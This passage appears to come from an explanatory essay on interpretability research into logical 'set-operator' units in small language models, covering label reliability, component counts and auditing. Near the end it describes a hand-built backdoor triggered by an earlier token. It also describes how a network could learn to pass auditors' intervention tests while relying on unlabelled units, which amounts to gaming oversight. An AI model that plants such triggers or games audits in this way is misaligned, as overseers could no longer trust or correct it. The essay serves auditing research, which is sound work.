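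An overseer who reads the labels in layer 0 will therefore mostly read duplicates, and each label in the deep layers describes a small part of something larger. For example, a pattern that responds to clause and sentence boundaries is spread over 21 units. Simple token properties are an exception. In layer 10, one unit detects newlines or digits at least as well as the best combination of all the "A and B" units.

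Ranking units by how strongly they vary would also mislead. In every layer, one pattern explains 74% to 90% of the variance in these units' activity, but in layer 10 restoring that pattern alone recovers only 3.7% of the lost performance. None of these figures is a count of logical operations, because a unit whose B is stuck at one half still writes along some direction.

### Installing "king and France"

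Oskin also wrote a label into a unit by hand. Oskin set the weights of A to the average difference in internal state between contexts with and without "king", and set the weights of B the same way for "France". The unit's "A and B" output peaked at 0.35 when both concepts were present and was 0 when only one or neither was present.

These four kinds of context form a truth table, so the experiment shows that the operator can compute "and" when someone supplies suitable operands. But Oskin chose both concepts and knew the label in advance, so the experiment doesn't show that training produces such operands. It also measured only the unit's output, not any effect on the model's text. And because 0.35 is below one half, an overseer who counts only outputs above one half as true would read this unit as false even when a king and France appear together.

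An ordinary unit can express this edit with a threshold, although the July paper presents it as one that such a unit can't express. If "king" and "France" each add 1 to a GELU unit's weighted sum and the unit subtracts 1.5, its output is about 0.35 when both are present and slightly negative otherwise. The ordinary models in these papers have no bias term to subtract the 1.5, but *Through the Looking Glass* describes how to build one from a part of the layer's input that hardly varies.

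In that paper, Oskin compared the two designs on a harder edit, which had to promote a chosen word only when one token was current and another had occurred in the previous 48 tokens. The edit worked in 31 of 90 attempts with set-operator units and in 28 of 90 with ordinary ones. With ordinary units, it depended much more sharply on the earlier token. The second operand mainly helped keep the edit from acting elsewhere.

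Another test in the same paper used outputs learned in training. Oskin amplified a unit and checked whether the words its output supposedly favours rose more than another unit's words. They did in 94% of trials in the ordinary model and 77% in the set-operator model, the lowest of the five designs. Meaningless names would give about 50%, so the names of the logical units' outputs carry some information, but they predicted the effect of amplifying a unit less well than the names in the ordinary model did.

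If an edit to a unit leaves unrelated text mostly undisturbed, that is not evidence that the unit's name is correct. In the July model, edits to crisp units disturbed unrelated text far less than edits to diffuse ones, but units whose outputs had recognizable names were, if anything, slightly worse places to edit.

### Fifteen contributors against 1,200

Labels would help an overseer most if only a few units determined each prediction. After "The cat is much bigger", the July model predicts "than". Oskin added up what each component contributes to that word's score and found about 15 effective contributors in the model trained with the decorrelation penalty, about 31 without the penalty, and about 1,200 in an ordinary model. The largest contributions came from a unit that responds to "longer" and "more", an attention head that reads "bigger", and a unit that responds to "less" and "weaker".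 A person can read a list of about 15 components, but the list is that short only for some predictions. For the word after "They will never", it runs to hundreds of components even in the decorrelated model.

*Through the Looking Glass* shows how much such counts depend on whether they include contributions that cancel. Suppose that two components add 3 and 2 to a word's score, 500 others add 0.1 each, and another 500 subtract 0.1 each. The small contributions cancel, so the two large components account for the whole net score of 5. If one ignores the signs, the total is 105, and reaching 90% of it takes 897 components. Oskin counted both ways in models with different types of feed-forward unit. The table gives medians over about a hundred confident predictions for each model.

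| Number of components | Ordinary (GELU) | Plain sigmoid | Set-operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplying 90% of the score, with signs | 53 | 34 | 36 |
| Supplying 90% of the total, ignoring signs | 23,971 | 13,851 | about 10,000 |
| Whose removal changes the prediction | 13 | 4 | 5 |
| Found by tracing all inputs back | 736 | 99 | 120 |

The 80 to 1 contrast reported in July falls to about 1.5 to 1 with signs and 2.4 to 1 without them. The comparison isn't exact, because the two papers used different set-operator models and the July figures describe a single word. An advantage as large as 80 to 1 might still exist for some words in the decorrelated model, but the September results give no reason to expect it in general. The gap of 736 to 120 is more substantial, but the plain sigmoid model does slightly better still, so the logic has no visible benefit.

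More than one short list of components may correctly explain a prediction. In the ordinary model, Oskin looked for small sets of components that reproduce a prediction when every other unit and attention channel at that position is switched off. The typical set had eight components out of 46,080. When Oskin repeated the search from a random starting point, the new set shared no components with the first for a fifth of the predictions. Disabling a set that explains an answer therefore may not change the answer.

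### The worst models looked the most readable

The readability test that compares a unit's weights with the tokens that activate it has a related weakness, because failed training runs pass it more easily than successful ones. The table shows Oskin's eight runs of two designs.

| Runs | Readability score | LAMBADA accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GELU, five successful | 33.6 to 38.4 | 24.8% to 27.4% |
| GELU, three failed | 40.7 to 49.2 | 15.2% to 21.4% |
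| Sigmoid, five successful | 66.6 to 71.1 | 24.3% to 27.4% |
| Sigmoid, three failed | 73.4 to 79.3 | 18.4% to 24.9% |

In both designs, a developer who chose the most readable of the eight runs would have chosen the one with the worst perplexity. The worst GELU run also looks perfect by the signed count, because a single component supplies 90% of a typical prediction and removing it changes the answer.

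The early layers of the failed GELU runs used the equivalent of 30 to 46 independent directions, compared with 98 to 107 in the successful ones. Checking for this drop would catch most of the failures, but one failed sigmoid run used a normal number of directions and still scored higher than every successful run. Oskin has no explanation for that run.

### Other routes to readable computation

Bilinear layers are the closest alternative to set-operator units. Each unit multiplies two weighted sums without passing them through a sigmoid. The layer is a sum of products of its inputs, so researchers can work out from the weights alone which inputs interact. Oskin reports that Pearce and colleagues (2025) found such layers competitive with ordinary ones of the same size. The weights describe the layer's arithmetic exactly, but the operands can take any positive or negative value, so "not B" has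 no natural form. Researchers also have to name the inputs, as they do for a set-operator unit.

Sparse autoencoders don't change the network's arithmetic. Researchers disagree about whether their features give shorter explanations than the network's own units. Oskin reports that Marks and colleagues needed about a hundred autoencoder features for a behaviour that took about 1,500 units. But Arora and colleagues found that about a hundred units were enough to control subject-verb agreement, and that explanations built from units were as short as those built from features.

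Fuzzy operators give a simple formula for combining A and B, but each operand is still a sum of 768 numbers. Weight-sparse transformers address this problem. Gao and colleagues trained transformers in which most weights are zero, so that each unit takes input from only a few others. Oskin describes the resulting circuits as small enough to reverse-engineer, and notes that Gao and colleagues verified them as both necessary and sufficient, though the models lose some capability. This verification is stronger evidence of how a network uses its parts than a built-in connective provides. The two approaches are compatible, and an operand with five inputs would be much easier to name than one with 768.

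### What an auditor could rely on

A logical label is safest to use as an alarm. If tests have confirmed that A responds to password requests, a high output from "A and not B" is good evidence of such a request, because the product can never exceed A. A low output is much weaker evidence that there is no request, since other units may carry the same information. Oskin similarly concludes from the deletion experiments that a unit's activity is "faithful evidence that a causally-used feature is active here", but does not prove that this unit caused the output.

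To use a label to explain a decision, the auditor would also need the range of values that each operand takes, the agreement for each row of the truth table, and a swap that changes the chatbot's answer in the way the label predicts. These results hold only for one set of weights, so the auditor would have to repeat the tests after further training.

Unlabeled parts of a model can undermine even a well-tested label. In Oskin's 48-token edit, an attention head detects the earlier token and records it along a randomly chosen direction, which a unit two or more layers later reads. That direction doesn't correspond to any word, and nothing else in the model is set up to read it. The ordinary model has plenty of room for such a channel because it mostly uses the equivalent of about 175 of its 768 dimensions. In the set-operator model, the sharpest version of the edit made the chosen word the top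 prediction when both tokens were present, but the word ranked 10,170th when the earlier token was absent. This version raised the loss on ordinary text by 1.6%, and a weaker version raised it by only 0.2%.

This is in effect a backdoor, a hidden behaviour activated by a trigger, and Oskin built it from bounded, logical units. The experiment isn't evidence that ordinary training creates such circuits, but someone with access to the weights could build one. The format helps an auditor a little. The operand that detects the trigger averages 0.997 when the trigger is present and 0.002 when it isn't, so it would stand out in a recording if the recorded text contained the trigger. If the trigger occurs once in a million tokens, a sample of 100,000 tokens has about a 10% chance of including it.

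All the set-operator language models in these papers are also small, with about 125 million parameters, and they only continue web text. They don't follow instructions, use tools or have any reason to deceive an overseer, so the experiments can't show whether the labels would reveal such behaviour. Oskin applied the signed counting to twelve models from other developers, with up to seven billion parameters, and again found small sets of 2 to 16 components that could produce a prediction. This supports the counting method at a larger scale, but none of those models contains set-operator units. The method also gives no credit to components that act only through others, so in a mixture-of-experts model it would miss the router, which chooses the parts of the network that process each token.

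### Selecting and training for readability

Rewarding readability in training can go wrong, though developers who want readable models will be tempted to do it. The crispness penalty, for example, produced operands that were perfectly crisp but never changed. The failed runs show that choosing among finished models by their scores can do similar damage, even with no penalty in the loss.

Rewarding the chatbot for passing the intervention tests would not remove the problem. Suppose training rewards it whenever setting A and B by hand changes its answer as the label predicts. The network could learn to base its answer on the labelled unit when an auditor sets A and B to extreme values, and on unlabelled units when A and B are in their normal range. The label would then pass the test but describe almost none of the chatbot's real decisions. It is safer to keep some tests out of training and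 model selection, and to run them on operand values and inputs that the developers have not optimized for.

Developers can also test whether the labels help auditors. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda describes a shift towards tasks on today's models where researchers can test whether interpretability helps. For example, developers could plant a backdoor in a network and compare how often auditors find it with and without the logical labels.
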